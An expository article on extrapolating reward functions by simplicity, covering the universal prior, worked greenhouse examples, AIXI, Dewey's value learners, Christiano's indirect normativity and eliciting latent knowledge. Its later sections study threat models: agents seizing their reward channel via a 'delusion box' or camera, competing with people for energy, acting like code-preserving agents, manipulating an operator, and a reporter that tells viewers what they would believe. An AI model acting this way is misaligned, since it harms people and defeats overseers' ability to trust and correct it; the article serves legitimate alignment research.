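# Extrapolating Rewards by Simplicity: Description Language, Uncomputability and the Malign Universal Prior

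## Reward functions, training data and the universal prior

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an AI system could bring about, as a measure of how good that situation is. In reinforcement learning, the system learns to act so that these numbers are high, so the choice of function largely determines what the system does. Designers can seldom write down the function they have in mind, so they label a finite number of situations as good or bad instead. Reward extrapolation uses these labels to decide the reward of unlabelled situations. One proposal is to extrapolate by simplicity, either by taking the shortest reward function that agrees with all the labels or by considering every such function and giving shorter ones more weight. The proposal rests on a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff began to publish in 1960.

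*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward function as a map from outcomes to real numbers. It distinguishes the designer's true reward, which the agent does not know, from the proxy that the agent optimises instead. Developers often obtain this proxy by fitting a neural network to people's choices between two stretches of behaviour. The true reward is then the function that the designers meant their labels to express, called the intended reward. A reward function is consistent if it agrees with every label in the training data. If every label is correct, the intended reward is consistent, but so are a great many other functions.

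Suppose a robot tends a greenhouse, and two facts describe every situation it can meet: whether the plants are healthy, and whether the camera above the beds shows green. The designers have labelled healthy plants with a green picture as good (1) and withered plants with a brown picture as bad (0). They have never labelled healthy plants behind a muddy lens, or withered plants behind a sheet of green plastic. Four reward functions fit both labels. They give a 1 for healthy plants, for a green picture, for both together, or for either. A robot that learned to value the green picture would have no reason to pull the plastic away. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that must work outside their training conditions, describes the general problem that when demonstrations cover only part of the possible states, the robot may recover a reward that explains the training data but misses what the person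 wanted.

### How many reward functions fit the labels

The greenhouse count is a small case of a rule that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state for any finite problem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Let there be n situations, k possible values and m labels. Each of the n − m unlabelled situations can take any of the k values, independently of the others, so k^(n−m) functions agree with the labels. Fixing the value of one unlabelled situation leaves n − m − 1 free, so exactly k^(n−m−1) of the consistent functions give that value, whichever value is chosen. In the greenhouse, n is 4 and k and m are both 2, so four functions fit the labels, and two of them give each value for the muddy lens.

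Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. Someone observes that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to know where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is given by about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess f1(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But f2(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, also fits, because the product is zero at all three observed inputs. It sends 0 to 9.

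Counting the functions in each family gives no formal reason to prefer f1 to f2. f1 is one of 361 straight lines modulo 19, while f2 is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a larger family has more chances to fit the data by accident. But f2 also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x^3 − 4x^2, which looks contrived only to someone who already expects lines. Fitting lines works well if the truth is f1 and badly if it is f2, and the reverse holds for fitting these cubics.

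A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior faces the same problem. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in, and a uniform prior gives every function the same probability. After m labels, the surviving functions are still equally probable. They split evenly over the k possible values in each unlabelled situation, so each value still has probability 1/k, and the labels have taught the reasoner nothing about those situations. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, guessing the next problem from the previous ones is a problem of the same form, and the same counting argument applies.

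Designers can collect more labels and choose which ones would be most informative. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures uncertainty by how much the reward functions still consistent with the data disagree about a pair of imagined courses of events, and uses such measures to find the most informative pair to ask a person about. But unless the possible functions are restricted further, each new label only cuts the number of consistent functions by a factor of k, and those that remain are still evenly split on every unlabelled situation. There are also far too many real situations to list. A preference among the consistent functions therefore has to come from outside the labels, and simplicity is the oldest candidate.

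### Programs and their lengths

At the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference, Solomonoff suggested to the computer scientist John McCarthy a class of problems in which one predicts how a sequence continues, given its beginning. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the work from there to a technical report of 1960 and a two-part journal paper of 1964. Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would repair the shortcomings of the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, whose courses he had attended in Chicago. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols, and in one of his four models he set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the computer inputs that produce it.

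A program, for this purpose, is a string of 0s and 1s that one feeds to a universal computer, meaning a machine that can imitate any other computing machine once it has the right instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) among programs p with U(p) = x,

where U is the universal computer. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. For the first, the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" is a complete description. The second is random, and nothing much shorter than the thousand digits will pin it down. The definition carries over to functions, so a reward function has a complexity too: the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any situation. K depends on the description language, that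 is, on the choice of U; hold that choice fixed for now.

To turn lengths into probabilities, we can give a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves the weight. This fails if every binary string counts as a program, because the weights of the 2^L strings of length L add up to 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff encountered this problem in the 1960 report and used an ad hoc correction factor. The clean solution is a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If a fair coin toss decides each bit, the tosses begin with a given program of length L with probability 2^(−L). Since no program begins another, the same run of tosses can't begin with two of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. This result is called Kraft's inequality.

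### The universal prior

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, applies this weighting to every program there is. The probability it gives to seeing a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p whose output starts with x.

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer produce x if bits were removed from the end. These programs form a prefix-free set. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer prints x, and perhaps more after it, when its input bits are fair coin flips. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a hundred 1s in a row, which a fair coin produces with probability of about 10^(−30). Suppose, for illustration, that some 13-bit program prints 1s forever. Then M gives the same string a probability of at least 2^(−13), or about one in eight thousand.

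Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the weighting from indifference. They treat all inputs of some large length N as equally probable, at 2^(−N) each. A program that reads only the first 10 bits accounts for 2^(N−10) of those inputs, one for each way of filling in the unused bits, so its total probability is 2^(−10). Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more bits unused.

Solomonoff induction predicts by Bayesian updating on this prior. After observing x, it assigns the continuation y the probability M(xy)/M(x). No program can calculate M exactly, but one can approach it from below. In practice, the shortest program contributes the largest term of the sum, and Gács and Vitányi conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not very different from predicting from all explanations.

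Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970, and this form of the formula owes much to him. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each reached the idea of complexity independently of Solomonoff, and it is called Kolmogorov complexity even though Solomonoff published first. For Solomonoff, complexity was a by-product. According to Vitányi's summary in *A General System for Machine Learning*, Solomonoff wanted one distribution that could replace any computable prior in Bayes's rule and give almost the same predictions.

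### One update by hand

Two programs can illustrate how the universal prior works. A greenhouse log records a 1 for each day the water pump ran and a 0 for each day it did not. The first program is a 10-bit instruction to copy the rest of its input to the output. With coin tosses as input, it predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 every day. The second is a 13-bit program that prints 1s forever. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9 if no other programs exist.

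On the first day the pump runs. Bayes's rule multiplies each program's probability by the chance the program gave to that outcome. This gives 8/9 × 1/2 = 4/9 for the copying program and 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 for the other. Dividing each result by their total, 5/9, gives new probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Further days of 1s shift more probability to the other program.

| Days of 1s so far | Copying program | All-1s program | Chance of a 1 tomorrow |
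|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The longer program starts three bits behind and gains one bit from each day's evidence, so it catches up after three days. A single 0 would rule it out permanently.

Evidence changes the relative weights of two programs only where the programs disagree. If both fit every label, the prior alone determines the ratio between them. Suppose instead that the two programs compute "the plants are healthy" and "the camera shows green", and that every label so far fits both. Each new label that fits both multiplies both weights by 1, so the ratio is still 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program after a million labels.

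### What the prior guarantees

The main attraction of the prior is a theorem about total error. Error is measured by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the event probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and three bits if it gave 1/8. The total loss of a predictor ν over a sequence x is −log ν(x), where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the entire sequence.

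Now mix any list of predictors, each with a positive weight w and the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture ξ gives x the probability ξ(x), the sum of w × ν(x) over the list. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in two lines that the mixture can never fall far behind any member ν of weight w:

1. ξ(x) ≥ w × ν(x), because the right-hand side is one term of the sum and no other term is negative.
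2. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, −log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) − log w.

The total loss of the mixture exceeds that of ν by at most −log w. In the pump example, the all-1s program has weight 1/9, so the bound is log 9, or about 3.17 bits. After six days of 1s, the mixture has lost exactly 3 bits and the all-1s program has lost none. The gap stays below 3.17 bits however long the run of 1s continues. Under the universal prior, a predictor whose program is L bits long has a weight of at least 2^(−L), so the mixture's extra loss is at most L bits.

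A predictor that uses the universal prior does almost as well, in total, as the best predictor that any reasonably short program could express, without knowing beforehand which one that is. If the best predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, and it holds even if an adversary picks them. For data from a computable random process, Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1986, also puts the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities below about 0.35 times the length in bits of a program for the process. Because this total is finite even over an endless sequence, the errors approach zero. Gács and Vitányi imagine a sequence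 with the binary digits of π in even positions and random digits in odd positions. The predictions approach certainty for the digits of π and a probability of one half for the random digits.

The log-loss theorem only bounds the mixture's loss relative to that of other predictors, so if every short program predicts badly, the mixture may too. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's predictions can fail to converge on the truth for an individual sequence even when some member's predictions do converge. The bound also covers only the total loss, so a predictor with 10 bits to lose may lose them all at once by giving a probability of about one in a thousand to the one event that mattered. Finally, the mixture keeps up with its best member by learning from each outcome, but the true reward of an unlabelled situation may never be observed.

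The proof also doesn't use simplicity. It works for any positive weights, even ones that favor long programs over short ones for the first billion entries on the list. Weighting by shortness only determines which predictors get a tight bound and which get a loose one. Sterkenburg concludes that the inequality in the first line, which Levin's work established for the universal prior, is what provably makes universal prediction reliable, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, adds. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to use the shortest description to choose between healthy plants and a green picture, because the theorem would hold just as well with the two weights exchanged.

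## How a reward would be extrapolated by simplicity

Comparing "the plants are healthy" with "the camera shows green" requires a definite procedure. The hypotheses are all the programs that take a description of a situation and return a number.

1. Run every program on every labelled situation.
2. Discard each program whose output differs from a label.
3. Give each surviving program the weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
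4. Score a new situation with the shortest survivor, or with the weighted average of the numbers that all survivors give.

No real computer can finish the first step, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. For now the procedure only defines an answer, without giving a way to compute it.

Step 2 treats every label as correct. If some labels may be wrong, we can lower the weight of programs that disagree with a label instead of discarding them. With an error rate of 1%, we multiply the weight of a yes-or-no program by 0.99 for each label it matches and by 0.01 for each label it doesn't.

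In either version, the designers must assume a rule linking rewards to labels, such as "the label equals the intended reward, apart from random errors in 1% of cases". Ordinary prediction needs no such rule, because a program that predicts the pump log can be checked against tomorrow's entry. A reward function predicts no observations until the designers add the rule, and the procedure doesn't test whether the rule is correct.

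### The greenhouse in numbers

Suppose the program for the intended reward, "the plants are healthy", is 300 bits long, and the program for "the camera shows green" is 280. These lengths are invented, but the second program is plausibly shorter, because checking a picture for green takes a little arithmetic on pixels, while recognising health requires some description of what a plant is. A program that combines the two conditions must contain both descriptions, so suppose it is 590 bits long.

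| Reward function | Length in bits (invented) | Healthy, green picture | Withered, brown picture | Healthy, muddy lens | Withered, green plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shows green | 280 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plants are healthy | 300 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 590 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 590 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two situations have labels. The prior odds favour the camera hypothesis over the plant hypothesis by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. The shortest hypothesis that fits both labels assigns a reward of 0 to the muddy lens and 1 to the green plastic. The weighted average assigns them about 0.000001 and 0.999999. More labels on healthy plants in clear view would not change these odds.

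If the designers give the muddy lens one reliable label of 1, that rules out "camera shows green" and "both", and "plants are healthy" outweighs "either" by 2^290 to 1. The reasoner now scores withered plants under green plastic 0, although nobody has labelled them. Weighting by simplicity is therefore an improvement on a uniform prior, under which a label on one situation taught the reasoner nothing about any other.

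More labels are needed if they are unreliable. With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, each label on the muddy lens shifts the odds toward the intended reward by a factor of 99. Three labels shift them by a factor of 970,299, just short of the 1,048,576 needed to make the odds even. After four, the intended reward leads by about 92 to 1.

To rule out a wrong generalisation with training data, someone still has to think of the case that exposes it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers training data with high ratings for real cases of happy people and low ratings for real cases of pointless suffering. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that learned this might build animatronic figures. Soares thinks it entirely plausible that designers would forget to include animatronics with a low label.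 A safe system would therefore have to notice where its labels give little information and ask its operators, but how it should choose its questions is an open problem. In Soares's example, a system spends one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest.

Weighting reward functions by simplicity is one way to decide which questions to ask first. A function with an arbitrary exception for windy days is longer than the same function without it, so it gets less weight. The system could start by asking about situations where the functions with the most weight disagree.

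### The shortest function or the average

The two variants agree in the greenhouse because the leading programs differ so much in length. They disagree when the lengths are close. Suppose a bed has withered. Replanting it takes a tenth of the season, so it scores 0.9 under both "camera shows green" and "plants are healthy". Covering it with green plastic takes no time, and scores 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

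A robot that uses only the shortest function lays the plastic if the camera program is shorter by a single bit. For a robot that averages, the plastic's score equals the camera program's share of the weight, so the robot replants as long as that share is below 0.9. If the camera program is three bits shorter, it gets 8/9 of the weight and the robot replants. If it is four bits shorter, it gets 16/17 and the robot lays the plastic. Averaging therefore protects against a small mistake in the ranking, but not against a gap of 20 bits.

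With averaging, a program with very little weight can also dominate the result, because the labels don't limit what it returns for unlabeled cases. The other variant mostly avoids this problem. Suppose a program matches every label but returns 10^100 for the muddy lens, and is 50 bits longer than the leading program. Its weight is about 10^(−15) of the leading program's, but it adds about 10^85 to the average. The designers can prevent this by admitting only programs whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

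A commenter on *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raised another objection, about how an agent that averages would behave. The commenter argued that children who watch someone act settle on the most likely goal, while such an agent may serve parts of several goals and commit to none. This is a fair worry about goals that are valuable only when fully pursued. But if the reward functions assign little value to a half-finished goal, the average in step 4 already reflects that.

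### Dewey's pool of utility functions

The averaging variant resembles a design by Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*. Dewey's hypotheses are utility functions, which here means reward functions that score a whole history of actions and observations. As *Value learning*, an overview of the field, recounts, Dewey gives the agent a pool of such functions in place of a single one, together with a probability for each function given the agent's history. The agent then picks the action a with the highest value of

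V(a) = the sum over histories h of P(h | a, past) × the sum over functions U of P(U | h) × U(h).

The first factor is the probability that history h follows from the action. The inner sum is the average score of that history, with each function weighted by its probability given everything in h, including any labels the agent would receive along the way. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why these later weights are needed with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone behaves sensibly only if it judges its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

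The formula also gives the agent a reason to ask questions, since an answer can change the weights, but the reason may be very weak. Suppose the greenhouse robot can ask about the plastic before it deals with the withered bed. By its own weights, there is about one chance in a million that the answer will favour health, in which case the robot gains 0.9 of a season by replanting. If a season lasts 100 days, the question is worth about seven seconds of growing time, and the robot will skip it if asking takes longer. So when the prior gives the right reward far too little weight, the robot has little reason to collect the one label that would correct the error.

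Dewey's agent, a value learner, treats feedback differently from an ordinary reinforcement learner. *Superintelligence 21* gives the example of an owner who calls some actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to want to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, and tricking the owner into repeating it only makes that evidence less reliable. This works only if the designers choose P(U | h) so that a label obtained by trickery doesn't count as evidence.

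An agent that already has some values may want to steer what it learns next. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) looks for conditions under which an agent avoids manipulating its own learning, and reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents with probability distributions over utility functions.

Dewey's design doesn't depend on simplicity. *Superintelligence 21* lists the choice of prior among the questions for further research, and a commenter there wondered why anyone should expect the pool to include an adequate utility function. With the universal prior, the pool contains every computable function, so it includes the intended reward if that reward is computable. But this doesn't guarantee that the intended reward gets much weight.

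### Reward as one more percept

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes an action at each step and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and output percepts, so it needs no separate pool of reward functions. It weights these programs as Solomonoff induction does, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards.

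In the greenhouse, a supervisor might press a key marked 1 or 0 every evening. The surviving programs would have printed the right camera pictures and keypresses so far, and extrapolating the reward would mean predicting the next keypress. The rewards are the labels, so no rule has to link them. Each evening's keypress also tests the predictions, so Solomonoff's guarantees about total error apply to rewards as they do to the pump log.

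But a program can predict the keypress correctly without judging the plants correctly. If the robot can reach the keyboard, a program that predicts a 1 whenever the robot presses the key is right. Soares concludes that rewarding a sufficiently intelligent system through its observations produces the intended behaviour only until the system gains decisive control of the reward channel. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, raises the same objection and describes an alternative by a contributor, Anja, who replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility value for the entire sequence of actions and observations. The keypress then loses its special role, but someone has to supply the utility function, which was the original difficulty.

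### Christiano's construction

Simplicity can also pick out a person, whose judgement then defines the reward. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked this idea out in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for specifying a goal through a process that would work out what is good, instead of stating the answer in advance.

1. Researchers make a detailed record of a real person's brain, for example by neuroimaging.
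2. H is the simplest program that accounts for the record. It serves as a mathematical model of the person, with sights and sounds going in and actions coming out. A search through all programs defines H, though nobody has to carry it out.
3. T is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. A formal description of the programming language Python, running without a memory limit, would be enough.
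4. The definition connects H to T and lets the virtual person think for as long as it takes. Christiano expects that person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, who might be copies, models of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth.
5. The process ends with a single number, U, and the AI system acts so as to make U as high as it can.

The last step puzzled several readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post in which Christiano presented the idea. They did not see how U could depend on what the AI system does, since U takes no input. It can, because the virtual people can use their unlimited computer to simulate the AI system, watch how it behaves, and return a high number if they approve. The system in our world would then have reason to behave in a way that earns a high number.

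The system never runs this calculation and only has to form reasonable beliefs about the result, much as a person can be confident that the virtual people would disapprove of torture. One commenter tested this step with a variation in which a cryptographic hash replaces the brain record. The hash is a short string that identifies the record, but nobody can feasibly recover the record from it. The definition of H then begins with a search for the record that matches the hash. U is still the same number, and people can still guess that torture would score badly, but an AI system could not work this out from the definition alone. The reply was that the system could use people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter doubted that a system with realistic computing power could build a usable model of a person, and didn't see how anyone could answer the system's questions without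 a formal definition of torture. The exchange shows that a system may be unable to use the definition of its goal even when that definition is precise.

This has the same form as reward extrapolation, with the brain record in place of the labels. It has a clear advantage, because researchers can record far more about a brain than they can label by hand, and can test H on recordings they held back. But the construction relies on H during a very long period of reflection with an infinitely powerful computer, which no recording covers. Commenters suggested that someone shut in a box to answer a moral question might grow resentful or ill, and that small early choices about the surroundings might change the final result. Christiano replied that the virtual person could make the surroundings pleasant, but acknowledged that values could also change because people who discover that they are hypothetical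 may revise their views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. The simplest program that fits the record may also describe much more than the person, as Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications*.

Christiano thought the construction was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, but did not consider it an adequate solution. *Indirect decision theory*, a later essay on Christiano's blog, keeps the appeal to reflection but leaves out the machinery. It defines the value of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and suggests applying the same test directly to actions. It does not define that process precisely, which the simplicity search was meant to do.

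### What the loss bound guarantees for a reward

The best argument for extrapolating by simplicity starts from the bound on total error. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that all labels are correct, and that the system predicts each label by a weighted vote of the surviving programs before seeing it. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the surviving weight predicted the wrong label, and the system discards them. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The intended reward is never discarded and has weight 2^(−300), so the system can make at most 300 mistakes, however many labels it predicts.

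The shortest survivor has no such guarantee, because each mistake may eliminate only one program and there can be astronomically many programs shorter than 300 bits. It does better if the labelled situations are a random sample. A function that is wrong in more than 1% of situations survives m random labels with a probability below 0.99^m. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^300 programs have 300 bits or fewer, so the chance that any program among them with such a high error rate survives is below 2^300 × 0.99^m. With 21,200 labels, this is less than 1%. The shortest survivor is no longer than the intended reward, so it is very likely to be right in at least 99% of situations drawn from the same source.

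Both bounds are useful only if the intended reward has a short description. Soares cites the thesis that human values are complex, meaning that they don't all follow from something simple, and fragile, meaning that an error in one dimension could destroy nearly all the value. If the intended reward took a billion bits to describe, the first bound would allow a billion mistakes, and the second would require about 69 billion labels.

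Even for a short reward, an error that no label reveals can recur indefinitely without counting toward the 300. The loss can also come all at once. In the greenhouse, the weighted average can match every label for years and then lose 20 bits on the first correct label for a muddy lens. This is the most the bound allows it to lose relative to the intended reward when these four functions are the only candidates.

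A mistake also counts the same however much harm it does. Misjudging one leaf and letting the entire crop die are one mistake each, and the guarantee for random samples likewise measures errors by how often they occur. But a robot that acts on its reward function changes how often situations occur. Green plastic over withered plants might turn up once in ten million days in a greenhouse run by people, so a reward function that gets this case wrong would pass almost any test on a random sample. A robot that values the green picture has a reason to create this situation every day. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that optimising an objective that leaves out some of the variables will often push those variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of them.

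## When the simplest reward describes the labels instead of the goal

Every label in the training data is the output of a labelling process, the physical chain of people, sensors and records that produces the labels. In the greenhouse, a supervisor looks at the beds and presses a key, and a computer stores the number. The reward function "whatever the labelling process outputs" is therefore consistent with every label, however many the designers add. A correct label given when the lens is muddy rules out "the camera shows green", but it can't rule out "whatever the labelling process outputs", because it is itself an output of that process.

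This rival agrees with the intended reward wherever the supervisor judges correctly. The two differ when something deceives the supervisor or when the robot presses the key itself. If some labels are wrong, only the rival fits all of them.

### What mistaken labels cost

The strict version of the procedure, which discards every program that disagrees with a label, discards the intended reward at the first wrong label. A longer program that combines the intended reward with a list of exceptions can survive. Suppose k of n yes-or-no labels are wrong. There are "n choose k" ways to pick k cases out of n, so it takes about log2(n choose k) bits to specify which labels are wrong. Stating k adds roughly log2(n) bits at most. The list doesn't have to include the wrong values, because a wrong yes-or-no label is always the opposite of the right one.

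| Labels | Mistakes | Bits to specify the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 803 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,073 |

At an error rate of 1%, the intended reward loses about 0.08 bits of weight with each further label. The tolerant version of the procedure, which assumes a 1% error rate, hardly changes this. After 1,000 labels with ten mistakes, the intended reward has lost about 81 bits, while a program that matches every label has lost between 14 and 15. The program has therefore gained about 66 bits on the intended reward.

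The rival's length depends on where the mistakes come from. If they follow from the supervisor's eyesight, training and habits, a program that describes the supervisor predicts them all, and its length doesn't grow with the number of labels. Suppose this program takes 800 bits and "the plants are healthy" takes 300 (both lengths are invented). With 1,000 labels, the intended reward and its exceptions together take less than 400 bits, much shorter than the rival. With 10,000 labels they take about 1,100 bits, so the rival is shorter and is chosen instead. Collecting more labels from the same process therefore makes the outcome worse.

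The shortest description that accounts for the mistakes sometimes leaves out the supervisor. If the supervisor's only fault is to mistake yellow leaves for disease, "healthy and without yellow leaves" fits the labels and is much shorter than a description of the supervisor. A robot with this reward would neglect a healthy yellow variety, but it would have no reason to touch the keyboard. A description of the full labelling process gains an advantage when the mistakes follow many patterns and have only the supervisor in common.

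If the supervisor's finger slips at random, a description of the supervisor can't predict which labels are wrong, so the rival needs a list of exceptions too. But if the description of each situation includes the keyboard, "the key that someone pressed" is a short program that fits even random slips. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI's hypotheses include "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". They expect this hypothesis to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually, because it is true. AIXI would then take control of its reward if it could, which is the danger Soares described.

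### The delusion box

The formal study of this problem goes back to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, in which Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. In their set-up, observations from an inner environment pass through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but it runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can make it output a reward of 1 at every step.

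The agent has to discover the box by exploring. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box yields full reward if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

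Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in two agents that receive no reward signal. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain sequence uses the box to produce it, and an agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from outputs it programmed itself.

In a second setup, the environment can also alter the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can collect full reward for as long as it survives.

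### A number on a box and a camera that reads it

Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already convinced the agent that it can control its inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) examine how an agent might reach that conclusion from ordinary rewards. They find that an agent can't separate the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

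Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Decoder. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learner as its reward. The box is always right, so the argument doesn't depend on mistaken labels. Two hypotheses still fit every past reward, because the reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

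The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will then equal the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

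Michael Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start out considering "the number on the box" far more plausible than "the number the camera sees".
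4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A simplicity prior bears on the third assumption. Suppose the hypothesis about the box is L bits shorter, which gives the other hypothesis a probability of about 2^(−L). Suppose also that controlling the camera would bring an extra half unit of reward per step for a million steps, and that running the test loses one unit of reward. The test is then worth running if 2^(−L) × 500,000 is more than 1, so a lead of 19 bits is enough to prevent it. Each doubling of the agent's time horizon raises this threshold by only one bit, so a lead of 100 bits would make a deliberate test pointless over any realistic horizon.

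Accidents can still provide the evidence without any effort. If a leaf blows in front of the camera, the hypothesis about the box needs an exception for that step, which adds about 20 bits to its description when there are a million steps. As with mistaken labels, a 100-bit lead is enough to cover five such accidents in a million steps, but not six.

Designers can also try to make the other assumptions false. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and plans only for the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world before then, and afterwards it can gain no more reward from that episode. They prove that the agent learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor. Under a further assumption, it also learns that intervening in the outside world doesn't affect its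 reward. This design targets the fifth assumption and limits the harm a wrong reward can do, but it doesn't supply the right one. Cohen acknowledges in the interview that the agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements. People outside the room also benefit only from what the operator has understood.

### Truthful answers and believable answers

The same ambiguity arises when people train a model to answer questions. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow.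 The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can give reliable answers only in cases they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers. The "direct translator" works out what is happening from the predictor's state and expresses it in human terms. The "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the predicted video would believe. They disagree when a plan is too sophisticated for the viewer to follow. If the training answers contain a viewer's mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and fits the data better. If they contain none, both reporters fit equally well, and the choice depends on what else the training process favours.

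Whether a complexity penalty favours the truthful reporter may depend on the predictor. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how a person understands the world and a method for drawing inferences from a video, but its length doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator, which reports truthfully, only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, so it may be shorter when the predictor is simple. Its definition of "diamond" may be short if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, longer if it works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to this growth, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would select the human simulator. They admit that the physics example isn't very realistic, and that it couldn't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity.

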